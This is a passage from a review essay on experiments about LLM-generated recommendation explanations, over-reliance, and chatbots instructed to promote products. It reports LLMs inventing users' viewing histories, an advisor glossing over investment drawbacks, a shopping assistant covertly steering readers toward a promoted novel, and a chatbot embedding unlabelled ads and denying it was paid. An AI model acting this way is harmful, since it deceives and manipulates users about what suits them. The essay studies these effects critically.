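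The explanations had no detectable effect on how much people liked the recommended films (p = 0.64). People who got explanations tended to agree that the text made them more likely to watch, but the group without explanations didn't answer that question, so we can't tell whether the explanations made anyone keener to watch. The experiment shows that naming a familiar film can make an explanation feel more transparent, even if that film had nothing to do with the recommendation. It doesn't show that people dislike true explanations, because the true ones were so vague.

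### When the reasons are made up

In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, Wardatzky, Inel and colleagues (2026) included explanations that could not have been true. Their recommender chooses films by following paths through a network of people, films, actors, genres and other facts, so the path is the actual reason for each recommendation. One path ran from a viewer to *Interstellar*, which the viewer had watched, then to the genre "drama film", and finally to the recommendation, *Dark Water*.

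The researchers had an LLM write explanations under 18 sets of instructions and tested five of these versions on people. They recruited 234 participants online and removed 18 who failed attention checks. Each of the remaining 216 saw one version and rated eight of that version's 20 explanations. Each version had 42 to 45 participants, and an average of 17 people rated each explanation. Participants scored the explanations from 1 to 5 on six statements, covering satisfaction, scrutability, transparency, understanding of why the film appeared, persuasiveness and the quality of the recommendation.

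| What the LLM received, besides the film | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Told to write for a lay user and aim for transparency | 3.63 |
| The same, plus the user's viewing history | 3.57 |
| Told to write for a lay user, plus the viewing history | 3.49 |
| The viewing history only | 3.49 |
| The recommender's path only | 3.12 |

The LLM wrote the highest-rated version without any information about the user or how the recommender worked, while the version with the real reason was rated lowest. When the researchers checked a sample of the highest-rated texts, they found that the LLM had invented a viewing history or a favourite genre.

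Participants may have rated the true explanations lower because they were brief, rather than because they preferred inventions to the truth. The path-based texts averaged about 28 words in a single sentence, the shortest of all 18 sets, while the longest set averaged about 150 words. Across the explanations that people rated, longer texts scored higher (a correlation of 0.46), and so did texts that were harder to read (a correlation of −0.31 between ratings and reading ease).

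But the correlation doesn't prove that length affected the ratings, because the path-based texts contribute to it. If all 20 of them were shorter and rated worse than the other 80, and length made no difference within either group, the correlation across all 100 would still be about 0.48. People may have preferred long texts, disliked the path-based texts for some other reason, or both. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to expand some of the true explanations to a full paragraph and cut some of the invented ones to a sentence.

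An explanation could get a low rating because it accurately reports a weak reason for the recommendation. For example, "You watched *Interstellar*, which is a drama, and so is *Dark Water*" is a weak case for a film. A person who rates it poorly may have understood the recommender and concluded that the recommender wasn't very good. In that case, the low rating is evidence that the explanation worked.

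Comparing the top two versions is a fairer test of accuracy, because their instructions differed only in whether the LLM received the viewing history. The average rating was 3.63 without the history and 3.57 with it, so at least in this setting, people didn't rate explanations higher when the LLM had real facts about the user. However, they were judging recommendations made for somebody else, and Wardatzky and colleagues acknowledge that people might spot false claims more easily in their own. The participants in Mons, who did get their own recommendations, complained about weak links between films.

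Of the six statements, the one with the highest average (3.78) was that the explanation "would help me to identify when the recommendations are wrong," even though four of the five versions contained nothing about how the recommender had made its choice. People also disagreed widely. Agreement on the five versions ranged from 0.04 to 0.11, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement, so an average of 3.63 is a poor guide to how any one person will react. The researchers also had LLMs rate the same texts, and the LLMs gave higher ratings to versions without the real path, as people did.

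### When the true explanation wins

Leng, Liu and Ruiz got the opposite result for restaurants in *Interpretable Recommendations and Parameter-Grounded LLM Explanations with Multi-Graph Attention*. Their recommender predicts ratings partly from similar restaurants and similar users, and learns how much weight to give each one. It can also show which features, such as outdoor seating, contributed to those weights. The system passes the most heavily weighted restaurants and features to an LLM and instructs it to mention nothing else, in order to keep the evidence in the explanation the same as the evidence behind the prediction.

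The researchers tested this with 1,363 people, who answered on behalf of their closest friend. After answering a few questions about the friend's tastes, participants imagined that the friend had given 4 out of 5 to two particular restaurants. They then saw a recommendation for a third, with one of four explanations or none. One explanation named the two restaurants as similar to the third, and another appealed to the tastes of the friend's friends. A third used SHAP, a common method for estimating after the fact how much each feature contributed to a prediction. The fourth used the evidence from the recommender itself.

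| Average rating from 1 to 7 | Matches friend's interests | Transparency | Trust | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4.77 | – | – | – |
| Similar restaurants | 5.47 | 4.89 | 4.73 | 4.66 |
| Friends' tastes | 5.48 | 5.03 | 4.76 | 4.73 |
| Features estimated with SHAP | 4.83 | 5.64 | 4.73 | 4.55 |
| The recommender's own evidence | 5.82 | 5.83 | 5.35 | 5.23 |

These effects are larger than those in the film studies. People rated how well the restaurant matched the friend's interests 1.05 points higher with the recommender's own evidence than with no explanation, a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation. Their ratings were about 0.3 standard deviations higher than with the two simpler explanations. Compared with SHAP, the recommender's own evidence scored 0.99 points higher on this question but only 0.19 points higher on transparency, and the transparency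 difference could be due to chance.

The wording of the experiment makes it hard to attribute this result to the explanation's truthfulness. In the version for friends who like a full bar, everyone first read that the friend's two restaurants offered chicken wings, bike parking and a casual atmosphere, and suited both lunch and dinner. The winning explanation then listed the same features as strengths of the new restaurant. The SHAP explanation also mentioned the casual atmosphere, along with a lively bar, but it added free WiFi, children and ample parking, which the scenario had not included. Participants could have favoured the winning explanation just because it matched the description they had read.

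The winning text was also more of an advertisement, ending with an appeal to "give Fanzone Wings & Ribs a try!" The way the method selects explanations may have caused this. In the full version, the LLM drafts several explanations, and other prompts have an LLM score each draft from the viewpoint of fans of similar restaurants. The scores cover effectiveness, efficiency, persuasiveness, satisfaction, transparency and trust, the same six qualities that participants rated. High ratings could come from this selection as much as from the evidence. A fairer comparison would put the SHAP features through the same drafting and scoring, and describe the friend's restaurants in terms that favoured neither explanation.

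Participants didn't see the recommender's calculation, so their ratings can't show whether an explanation matched it. Only the people who built the system can confirm that the evidence cited in an explanation is real. Tying explanations to the recommender's evidence is still a sensible design.

An honest explanation can even lower ratings. Feng and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Sun and colleagues, in which 341 people evaluated a system that recommended fitness plans. Participants trusted its recommendations less when the explanation revealed that it had used their friends' activity on social media, because they worried about privacy and identity. Leaving that information out could have raised the trust score.

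### Prompts and tone

Developers can change an explanation's style by rewriting the prompt, without changing the recommender. People seem to prefer flexible LLM text to fixed templates. Feng and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Lubos and colleagues, in which 97 people rated LLM-written explanations higher than template sentences for trust and satisfaction. In another 2024 experiment, Silva and colleagues found that 94 people liked both generic and personalised explanations of films. Personalising the explanations made them seem more effective when the recommendations were less relevant. That might mean that the text helped people see why a film didn't suit them, or that it made a poor match look better, and ratings can't distinguish the two.

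There is less evidence on tone. Wardatzky and colleagues summarise a 2025 study in which Okoso and colleagues had LLMs write explanations in six tones, including humorous and formal, for three kinds of product or service. The effect of tone depended on what the system was recommending and who was reading.

In *How Prompting Shapes LLM-Generated Explanations for Recommender Systems*, Oshchepkov and Tommasel compared four prompts for explaining music and film recommendations. An LLM, GPT-4.1-mini, did all the rating, and no people took part. The scores are evidence about the texts and about what might be worth testing on people, but they don't show how people respond.

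The most worrying result came from a recommender that offered everyone the same popular items, apart from ones they already knew. People rated its template explanations, which could include little beyond an item's popularity, 1.9 out of 5 for music and 2.3 for films. When the LLM received the user's profile and wrote in the voice of a critic, the ratings rose to 4.2 for both. With the same prompt, ratings were 4.3 to 4.5 for two recommenders that did take each user's tastes into account. A good writer could link a hit song to almost anyone's favourites, so the explanation hides that the system ignored the user's tastes when choosing the item.

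Compared with a plain prompt containing the same information, the critic's voice raised persuasiveness by about 0.3 points and lowered transparency by about 0.1. If people respond similarly, a company that tests prompts by asking customers whether the text is convincing will end up favouring the critic's voice. Maes, Michiels and Smets warn in *Mitigating Misleadingness in LLM-Generated Natural Language Explanations for Recommender Systems* that plausible but inaccurate explanations could mislead users on a large scale.

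### What ratings can and can't establish

Ratings are good evidence of how an explanation comes across. They can show that people find a text vague, repetitive or pushy, which checking the text against the recommender's code would not reveal. If people are randomly assigned to different texts, ratings can also show that one text makes them more willing to watch a film than another does, or at least more likely to say they would watch it.

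These ratings don't show that people understood the recommender or made better choices. None of the experiments asked people to predict what the recommender would do next, and people gave high marks for transparency to explanations that had nothing to do with how it worked. Nobody had to watch the films or eat at the restaurants, so the researchers couldn't compare people's expectations with their experience.

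Balog and colleagues' older experiment on slanted film reviews came closer to testing whether people chose well, because it recorded which film they picked and compared this with a prediction of what would suit them. The researchers also went through reviews by hand to find what people had praised or criticised about each film. This takes much more work than adding a statement to a questionnaire, but without some idea of which option is better for someone, we can't tell whether a rise in willingness to watch is good or bad.

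A reasonable defence of ratings is that people have to accept an explanation before it can help them. Even a faithful explanation is useless if everyone skips it, and people who distrust a recommender may ignore its good suggestions along with the bad. The restaurant experiment by Leng and colleagues gives this some support. Across all four explanations, the six ratings together accounted for about half of the variation in whether participants thought their friend would click on the recommendation.

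However, some ratings were much more strongly associated with expected willingness to click than others. With the other ratings held equal, willingness rose by 0.31 points for each extra point for persuasiveness, 0.25 for trust, and 0.005 for effectiveness, meaning whether the explanation helped the friend evaluate the restaurant. The ratings overlap so much that they are hard to separate, and all the answers came from the same people in the same sitting. Still, a company that chose explanations for the clicks it expected from them would have little reason to care whether they helped people decide.

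Ratings are easiest to defend when a developer has already checked that the candidate explanations are accurate. Choosing between explanations by rating is then sensible, because people are also more likely to read the one they like more. If nobody has checked, people may well rate an invented explanation higher, as the 216 people who rated films for strangers did.

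## Experiments that can tell good advice from bad

Some researchers test whether people can tell good advice from bad by setting tasks with a correct answer or asking an expert to judge the options in advance. Others wait until people have tried the item before assessing the advice. Most of these experiments tested search tools, quiz answers or financial advice instead of recommenders, but they show much better than ratings do whether people notice when an LLM is wrong.

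### Choosing between two cars

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, recruited 90 people in the United States to buy vehicles for an imaginary delivery service. Each of the five tasks offered two SUVs, and the right choice was the one with more cargo space for its length. Participants were randomly assigned either an ordinary search engine, which returned links, or a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which answered in sentences.

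The first four tasks involved popular cars that the LLM usually described correctly. The fifth included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner, and the LLM tended to give the 4Runner's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down, which made the roomier car look like the smaller one.

| | Search engine | LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Average searches per task | 2.5 | 1.9 |
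| Correct choices in the first four tasks | 92% | 95% |
| Correct choices in the fifth task | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the experience, from 1 to 5 | 3.10 | 4.41 |

The LLM halved the time people needed, with no detectable loss of accuracy on the first four tasks. On the fifth, about half of its users chose correctly, compared with 93% of people using the search engine, so most of the LLM users who chose wrongly could have done better without it.

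In the fifth task, the LLM gave 27 of its 51 users a wrong answer, and all 27 chose the wrong car. The other 24 got right answers and chose the right car. Nobody who saw the wrong figure searched for it again. Whether people got a right answer depended largely on how they worded their question. Among those who searched only once, most who got a wrong answer had pasted in the question from the instructions, while those who got a right answer had tended to rephrase it.

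The two groups rated the reliability of their results almost identically, although about half of the LLM users had just received a wrong answer. A company relying on these ratings would have concluded that the LLM was as reliable as the search engine and much more pleasant to use.

Even uncommon errors could cancel out the LLM's advantage in accuracy. If we take the figures at face value, the two tools lead to equally good decisions overall when about 6% of comparisons are like the one with the 4Runner. The LLM's three-point lead on the easier tasks could be due to chance, so the true break-even point might be lower. People would still save time, which may matter more to them when a mistake would have minor consequences.

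### Highlighting doubtful numbers

In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues tested whether a simple warning would help. An LLM writes text one small piece at a time and calculates a probability for each possible next piece. The researchers highlighted a measurement in red if its probability was 50% or lower. Of the 120 participants, some saw only these red highlights, some also saw green highlights on the more probable numbers, and some saw plain text. Everyone used GPT-3, an older model, because probabilities weren't available for GPT-3.5.

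In the last of three tasks, the LLM's first answer was often wrong. The right car was chosen by 26% of people who saw plain text, 53% of those who saw red highlights and 58% of those who saw both colours. The highlights helped mainly by prompting people to search again. According to *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), the first version of the paper, people ran an average of 2.2 searches in this task with plain text, 3.0 with red highlights and 3.6 with both colours.

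The highlights also led people to doubt the tool and search further mostly when its first answer was wrong. Some participants asked for the whole comparison in their first query, so they could have stopped there. With plain text, 2 of 19 of these participants asked a useful follow-up question after a right answer, and 2 of 19 did after a wrong one. With highlights, 5 of 24 did after a right answer and 15 of 31 after a wrong one. The highlights did not clearly lower people's ratings of the tool's reliability.

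However, the experiment made searching again more useful than usual. The researchers had given the LLM the correct measurements for every query except the first one in the last task, so people who asked again could get the right figures, whereas an ordinary system might repeat its mistake. An LLM can also assign a high probability to a wrong number, so the probabilities are an imperfect guide to accuracy. The experiment shows that people respond sensibly to accurate warnings, but developers still need a way to produce them. Even with these warnings, more than 40% of people chose the wrong car.

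### A cheerful financial advisor

Whether an investment suits someone depends on what that person wants, so it is harder to look up than a car's cargo space. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) tested investment advice in a laboratory with 64 people, 60 of whom provided usable data. The advisor ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta.

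Each participant read a description of one of three imaginary investors and played that role. Each investor had three preferences. One, for example, wanted stable returns, well-established companies and regular dividends. The LLM first interviewed the participant to find out these preferences. The participant then discussed four stocks with the LLM, one at a time, and ranked the stocks by how much they wanted to invest in each.

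A financial expert had scored every stock from 0 to 3 according to how many of the investor's preferences it met. Takayanagi and colleagues compared the participant's ranking with the expert's using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relationship and −1 for the reverse order. For four stocks without ties,

correlation = 1 − (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ 10

A participant who swaps the top two stocks gets 1 − (1 + 1) ÷ 10 = 0.8, while one who swaps the best and the worst gets 1 − (9 + 9) ÷ 10 = −0.8. This score measures the participant's decision rather than the advice, so an advisor also scores lower when people misunderstand its advice.

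The LLM's interviews captured 70% of the preferences on average, compared with 85% for a human expert's. The LLM came close to the expert for two of the investors. For the third, who liked undervalued companies and risk, it captured only 53%, about what guessing would achieve. Some participants confused different types of stock, and the LLM sometimes recorded a preference that contradicted what the participant had said.

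| Correlation with the expert's ranking | Everyone | Over half of preferences captured | Half or fewer captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not use the interview | 0.11 | – | – |
| Used the interview | 0.31 | 0.48 | −0.23 |
| Used the interview, extroverted persona | 0.12 | 0.24 | −0.29 |
| Used the interview, conscientious persona | 0.26 | 0.37 | −0.03 |

Personalised advice clearly helped when the interview had gone well. When it had gone badly, people's rankings had little relation to the expert's and leaned slightly towards the opposite order. Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that the LLM steered these people towards unsuitable stocks. They may be right, but they did not randomly assign people to good and bad interviews. Someone who confuses two types of stock could give the LLM misleading answers and then also misjudge the stocks, regardless of its advice.

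Participants barely noticed whether the advice was personalised. On average, they rated their agreement with "The advisor understands my needs" at 5.72 out of 7 for the advisor that used the interview and 5.76 for the one that ignored it. Being asked about their preferences may have been enough to make people feel understood.

#### Did people prefer the worse advisor?

In the other half of the study, 31 people tried two personalised advisors with different personas. The extroverted one used more positive language and tended to skip over serious drawbacks, while the conscientious one used more negative and uncertain language. Participants were more willing to use the extroverted advisor to help them decide (5.46 against 4.89 out of 7, p = 0.005), even though their rankings matched the expert's less closely after talking to it.

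Takayanagi and colleagues also conclude that people were more satisfied with the extroverted advisor and had more emotional trust in it, but the evidence is weak. The difference in satisfaction could be due to chance (5.58 against 5.27, p = 0.18), and so could the difference in emotional trust across all participants (p = 0.60). Emotional trust was significantly higher only among people whose preferences both advisors had captured (5.24 against 4.71, p = 0.034). That was one of 14 comparisons between the personas, so it is quite possibly a false positive.

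It is also uncertain whether the extroverted advisor led to worse decisions. The paper reports no significance test for the difference between 0.12 and 0.26. I roughly calculate that if everyone had ranked the stocks at random, the two averages would still differ by this much about a third of the time. The study is therefore good evidence that a cheerful manner makes people keener to use an advisor, but only weak evidence that they preferred an advisor who served them worse. Still, nothing suggests that they preferred the extroverted advisor because it led to better decisions.

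### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Researchers need to vary the parts of an LLM's answer separately to find out which ones affect reliance. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, a preregistered experiment with 308 people. Each participant answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot that was right half the time. Its answers came with a paragraph of explanation, links to three sources, both or neither.

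| What came with the answer | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Correct decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

People who saw only the answer followed wrong answers more often than right ones, because the wrong answer often seemed more plausible. Kim and colleagues had deliberately chosen questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study. The differences between rows are therefore more informative than the rates themselves.

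Explanations made people more likely to follow both right and wrong answers. The increase was larger for right answers, so decisions improved slightly overall, but the difference between the two increases could be due to chance. Sources made people follow right answers more often and wrong ones less often.

When there were no sources, participants rated explanations of right and wrong answers almost the same for how well they justified the answer, averaging 5.52 and 5.51 out of 7. Explanations also made people more confident after seeing a wrong answer, and reduced the share who said they would ask a follow-up question from 65% to 28%. In a conversational recommender, a follow-up question is often the easiest way to discover a mistake, so a convincing explanation could make people less likely to find one.

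Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source reached the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them, though the people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. The links were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Links to a shop's own product pages might offer less protection, since those pages could repeat the claims the customer wants to check.

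Some people noticed when Theta's output contradicted itself. For example, it put more than two-thirds of South Americans in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, a share of about half. People followed 70% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. Only three questions had such contradictions, so other features of those questions may account for part of the difference. But Spatharioti and colleagues also found, while designing their car experiment, that asking the LLM to show its work helped people spot inconsistencies. The same mistakes would be harder to spot without contradictions.

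#### When an explanation improves decisions

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested whether more persuasive explanations make people's decisions worse. The 320 participants predicted either whether a person's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a course, based on facts about that person. Everyone saw a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Some saw only the prediction, while others also saw a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

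People followed the LLM more often when it gave explanations, whether it was right or wrong, and the explanations had no detectable effect on accuracy. This happened even though participants learned after every decision whether they had been right. The result resembles the invented laptop example, in which an explanation made customers more likely to follow advice but no better at judging it. Exploratory analyses suggested that the more persuasive explanations may have made people slower and worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

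Cohen, Feng and Bloch call this pattern the "Persuasion Paradox", because fluent explanations make people more confident and more reliant without reliably making them more accurate. In three experiments, they found that the effect depends on the task. For visual puzzles, in which people choose the shape that completes a pattern, explanations didn't improve accuracy beyond the LLM's answer alone, and they made people much less likely to recover from its errors. People did better when they saw the probability of each answer, or when the system left uncertain cases to them. For logic problems written in words, however, LLM explanations led to the highest accuracy and the best recovery from errors, ahead of both probabilities and explanations written by experts.

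One possible reason is that readers can check each step of a logical argument against the problem, whereas a description of a visual pattern may sound right even if the LLM has misread the picture. If so, explanations of recommendations should help most when people can easily check their claims. For example, a shopper can check "This laptop weighs 1.2 kg, and you asked for less than 1.5 kg" against the specifications, but would have to watch a film to find out whether its "quiet intensity will win you over".

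### What people do when they over-rely

In their study with planted errors, Liu and colleagues identified five patterns of behaviour associated with over-reliance. People who over-relied less tended to read the task carefully before starting, find the specific passage they needed and edit text after pasting it. People who over-relied more tended to skip this reading, return repeatedly to the LLM's answers and copy whole sections at once.

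Some people also asked the LLM a follow-up question because they had doubts, then accepted the false information anyway. Follow-up questions helped in the car experiment because the researchers had made sure correct measurements were available on the second attempt. A chatbot that defends its original claim could talk a customer out of a justified doubt. Companies therefore shouldn't treat a long conversation, or one with many questions, as proof that a customer has checked a recommendation.

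These patterns are associations, so they don't show whether changing behaviour would reduce over-reliance. For example, someone who knows a subject well may both read more carefully and spot more errors. A useful experiment would test whether prompting people to check one important claim, only when they seem about to copy an answer without reading it, helps them more than it annoys them.

### From quiz answers to recommendations

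None of these tasks was a recommendation in the usual sense, where people choose something for themselves from a list that a recommender has ranked. In the car experiment, the researchers chose the two options and the LLM supplied the measurements. The financial advisor discussed stocks that the researchers had picked, and it wasn't supposed to promote any of them. The other experiments were about facts, puzzles and predictions.

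The findings probably apply best to factual claims in a recommendation, such as a laptop's weight, a fund's fees or a film's running time. People often accepted such claims without checking them, and rated the system just as highly when it was wrong. Participants compared two SUVs, which is much like a shopper comparing two laptops in a chatbot.

The size of the effects is less likely to carry over. The researchers either chose questions the LLM often got wrong or made it give wrong answers, so errors were far more common than in a good commercial system. The LLMs were also early or small, and current models would avoid many of these mistakes. But people won't necessarily catch more of the errors that remain, because checking the next product will seem like a waste of time if a chatbot has been right about the last fifty.

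People might be more careful with their own money. Spatharioti and colleagues paid participants a flat fee of $4 or $5 whatever they answered, whereas most people would check a car's boot before buying it. People can also learn from experience. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people followed a deceptive LLM less and less over successive questions, while their willingness to follow a truthful one remained stable. People get less complete feedback on recommendations, because they find out whether they were misled about a film only if they watch it, and they usually don't learn that they would have loved a film the recommender left out.

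The biggest difference is what users already know. Few people know the cargo space of a 4Runner, and many participants in the financial study knew little about stocks. But most people have some idea of which films they like, which might protect them from a persuasive but unsuitable recommendation.

### When the right answer is a matter of taste

Whether people rely too much on a film recommender depends partly on how well they can predict their own enjoyment. People who predict it poorly may do well to follow a recommender that is often wrong, but a recommender can harm people who predict it well by talking them out of their own judgement.

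Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tested this in *You Know What You Will Like*, using data from MovieLens, a non-commercial film recommendation site run by the University of Minnesota. In 2023 and 2024, the site asked members to predict their ratings of films they said they hadn't seen. Members made 26,020 predictions. For 551 of these, made by 277 members, the member rated the film at least a day later, on a scale from half a star to five stars.

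Chen and colleagues compared these forecasts with the site's own predictions and with recommenders they trained on up to 33 million ratings. One recommender used patterns across everyone's ratings, another used each member's ratings of similar films, and a third combined all the available predictions with other information about the film and the member.

| | Correlation with later rating | Average error in stars | Pairs of films in the right order |
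|---|---|---|---|
| Member's own forecast | 0.69 | 0.61 | 72% |
| Combined model | 0.59 | 0.72 | 66% |
| Similar films | 0.56 | 0.73 | 67% |
| Patterns across all ratings | 0.54 | 0.73 | 64% |
| MovieLens | 0.34 | 0.84 | 56% |

People predicted their own ratings better than any of the recommenders did. They may have seen the trailer, loved the director's earlier work without rating it, or heard about the film from a friend. A recommender that learns from ratings doesn't have this information.

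The last column shows how often each forecast correctly predicted which of two films a member would later rate higher, counting only pairs that the member rated differently. Random guessing would get 50% right. Members did clearly better than MovieLens, but their lead of 5 to 8 percentage points over the trained models could be due to chance. Only 77 members had given different ratings to at least two films, so the result also doesn't show that members and the trained models are equally good.

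These measures matter for different decisions. A viewer choosing between two films only needs to know which is better, and a well-trained recommender may be about as good a guide as the viewer's own judgement. To decide whether either is worth watching, the viewer also needs to know how good it is likely to be. On average, MovieLens overestimated the later ratings by half a star and two of the trained models overestimated them by about a third of a star, while members' own forecasts were almost exactly right.

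For these films, someone who replaced their own forecast with a recommender's would have increased their average error by 0.1 to 0.2 stars. That is a small loss for one evening, but it is avoidable because people and recommenders draw on different information. When Chen and colleagues added members' forecasts to all the information the recommenders had, the average squared error fell by 26%.

People can't easily tell when to overrule the recommender. Their forecasts were more accurate when they felt certain, but mainly because they felt certain about films they expected to love or hate, and recommenders rarely predict such strong reactions. Once Chen and colleagues accounted for this, a person's certainty no longer indicated whether they or the recommender was more likely to be right. Among members who made the same forecast, the most certain were also the most overoptimistic.

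#### The films that nobody rated

The 551 ratings cover only 2.1% of the forecasts, and they are not a random sample. Members later rated 10.2% of the films they had predicted they would give five stars, and 0.6% of those they had predicted they would give one. We therefore know little about films that people expected to dislike and avoided, including any they would have loved.

Chen and colleagues tried to correct for this by giving more weight to ratings of films that members had been unlikely to rate. Members still did better than the models in that comparison, with a correlation of 0.75 against 0.54 or less. But the correction works only if the recorded information accounts for which films people rated. That assumption would fail if, for example, members stopped watching disappointing films halfway through and didn't rate them. MovieLens members are also enthusiasts, and they ignored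 98.8% of the requests for a forecast, so those who answered may know their own tastes unusually well.

Members' forecasts may also have influenced their later ratings, but this probably isn't the main reason the two were correlated. The correlation was still 0.69 when at least 30 days had passed between them. In another 238 cases, members forecast their ratings of films that they had rated long before and apparently forgotten. These forecasts can't have influenced the old ratings, but the correlation was still 0.67. The trained models did at least as well as the members on these films, most of which were old and popular.

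#### Forecasts before and after the sales pitch

This comparison didn't include a language model, and members didn't read a persuasive explanation before making their forecasts. An LLM-based recommender might predict ratings better than the models Chen and colleagues tested, especially if people tell it about the trailer or the director. It might also change people's forecasts. Chen and colleagues cite a field experiment on MovieLens by Aridor and colleagues, in which recommendations changed what members expected of films and, as a result, what they watched.

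To measure over-reliance in matters of taste, researchers could therefore ask for a forecast before people see the recommendation and again after they have read the explanation. Once someone has watched and rated the film, the benefit of the recommendation is

benefit = |first forecast − later rating| − |second forecast − later rating|

Suppose a viewer expects to give *Arrival* 3 stars, raises this to 4.5 after reading the explanation, and then gives the film 3.5 after watching it. The benefit is 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5, so the explanation made the forecast half a star less accurate. If the viewer gives the film 4.5 instead, the benefit is 1.5 − 0 = 1.5, and the viewer was right to follow the recommendation despite the lower first forecast.

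Researchers would need to assign the films, or they would again miss the ones that people avoid. They would also need a group that watches the same films without reading the explanation, because praise can affect the final rating. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which showing people a predicted rating pulled their own rating towards it. Without this group, an explanation that raised both the forecast and the final rating by a star would seem perfectly accurate.

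## Experiments in which the recommender promotes certain products

Nobody profited from the LLM's errors in the experiments on good and bad advice, but a shop may have reasons to make its chatbot favour some products, such as a higher margin or a payment from the brand. Researchers imitate this by instructing an LLM to promote certain items. They measure the persuasion lift, which is the rise in the share of people who choose a promoted item compared with a condition without that promotion.

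### Persuasion and manipulation

People choosing the promoted product more often doesn't show that they were treated badly, since a good bookseller also changes customers' minds. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) defines persuasion as an intentional attempt to change someone's attitudes, beliefs or behaviour in a particular direction, which covers both honest advice and fraud. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (Halimeh, Jannach and Müller, 2026) uses a narrower definition that excludes coercion and deception.

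A recommender can promote a product by giving people relevant reasons or by manipulating them. A relevant reason is true and bears on what the person wants, such as a book's length for someone who needs a short one. Manipulation influences people in some other way, for example by hiding a drawback, falsely claiming that a product is popular or concealing that a sponsor paid for the recommendation.

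A recommender can manipulate people without lying. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) includes a conversation in which a chatbot was instructed to promote Haruki Murakami's *Norwegian Wood* over *Kafka on the Shore*. The reader said they liked fantasy and crime novels. The chatbot admitted that a fantasy fan might lean towards *Kafka on the Shore*, then suggested that *Norwegian Wood* would be a refreshing change. When the reader said they were open to new things, it praised their adventurous spirit and called *Norwegian Wood* "particularly compelling" for them. Its reasons sounded personal, but its instructions had settled which book to promote before the conversation began. With the opposite instructions, it could have used the reader's taste for fantasy to promote *Kafka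 on the Shore*.

To tell persuasion from manipulation, researchers need to measure at least four things: whether the promotion changed what people chose, whether they knew someone was selling to them, whether the promoted item suits them as well as the one they would otherwise have picked, and whether they regret the choice once they learn how it came about. Someone who recognises a sales pitch and gets a book they love has little reason to complain. But a person has been manipulated if they get a worse book from an adviser they thought was impartial, even if they feel no regret because they never find out.

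### Two early experiments

In January 2024, Werner and colleagues had 528 people in the United Kingdom chat with a GPT-4 shopping assistant about the two Murakami novels for ten minutes, then say which they would want to buy. The assistant had instructions to promote one book subtly and not to lie. A given book's share of choices was about 36 percentage points higher when the assistant promoted it than when it promoted the other. Werner and colleagues describe this as 36% of people switching their choice depending on which book the assistant promoted, but each person chose only once, and the figure is a difference between two groups.

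This isn't the persuasion lift, because no group used a neutral assistant. Let *a* be the share choosing *Norwegian Wood* when the assistant promotes it, *b* the share choosing it when the assistant promotes the other book, and *n* the unknown share with a neutral assistant. Then

lift for *Norwegian Wood* + lift for *Kafka on the Shore* = (a − n) + (n − b) = a − b = 36 percentage points

The average lift is therefore 18 points, whatever *n* is. The experiment can't show whether the two books gained equally.

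Afterwards, 39% of participants didn't say that the assistant had tried to influence them, even though the instructions had told them that it served a seller who preferred to sell some books over others. The steering also worked on those who noticed it, and the evidence that it worked less well on them is weak (p = 0.09). But the purchase was hypothetical, and the researchers had picked two novels by the same author with similar prices and ratings, so most people had little reason to resist.

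*GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) studied advertisements inside a general-purpose chatbot. The 179 participants spent about half an hour on tasks such as planning meals and drafting a cover letter. Some got ordinary answers, some got answers with product advertisements woven into the text, and some got the same kind of advertisements with a small "Sponsored" link below the answer. Half of the participants used GPT-4o and half used the older GPT-3.5, so each of the six groups had about 30 people.

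Tang and colleagues report that 49.15% of participants noticed no ads even with the disclosure. That percentage matches 29 out of 59, and they say elsewhere that 29 people neither noticed nor clicked on the "Sponsored" link. The figure therefore seems to be the share of people in the two labelled groups who missed the label, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. In the groups with advertisements, between 67% and 88% of people noticed products or brands, but many took them for ordinary suggestions.

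People rated GPT-4o's answers as more credible and helpful when they contained unlabelled advertisements, and some mistook the links for references. In one unsubtle case, a participant who asked for help with a cover letter got a paragraph praising the design platform Canva as part of the applicant's hobbies.

Only four people clicked on the label, but about 18 asked the chatbot about the advertisements or told it to stop. GPT-4o usually stopped advertising when told to, while GPT-3.5 struggled to. One participant asked the chatbot whether it was being paid to advertise, and it said no. People may look for a disclosure by asking the chatbot for one, which doesn't help if the answer is misleading.

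### Choosing a book from a sponsored assistant

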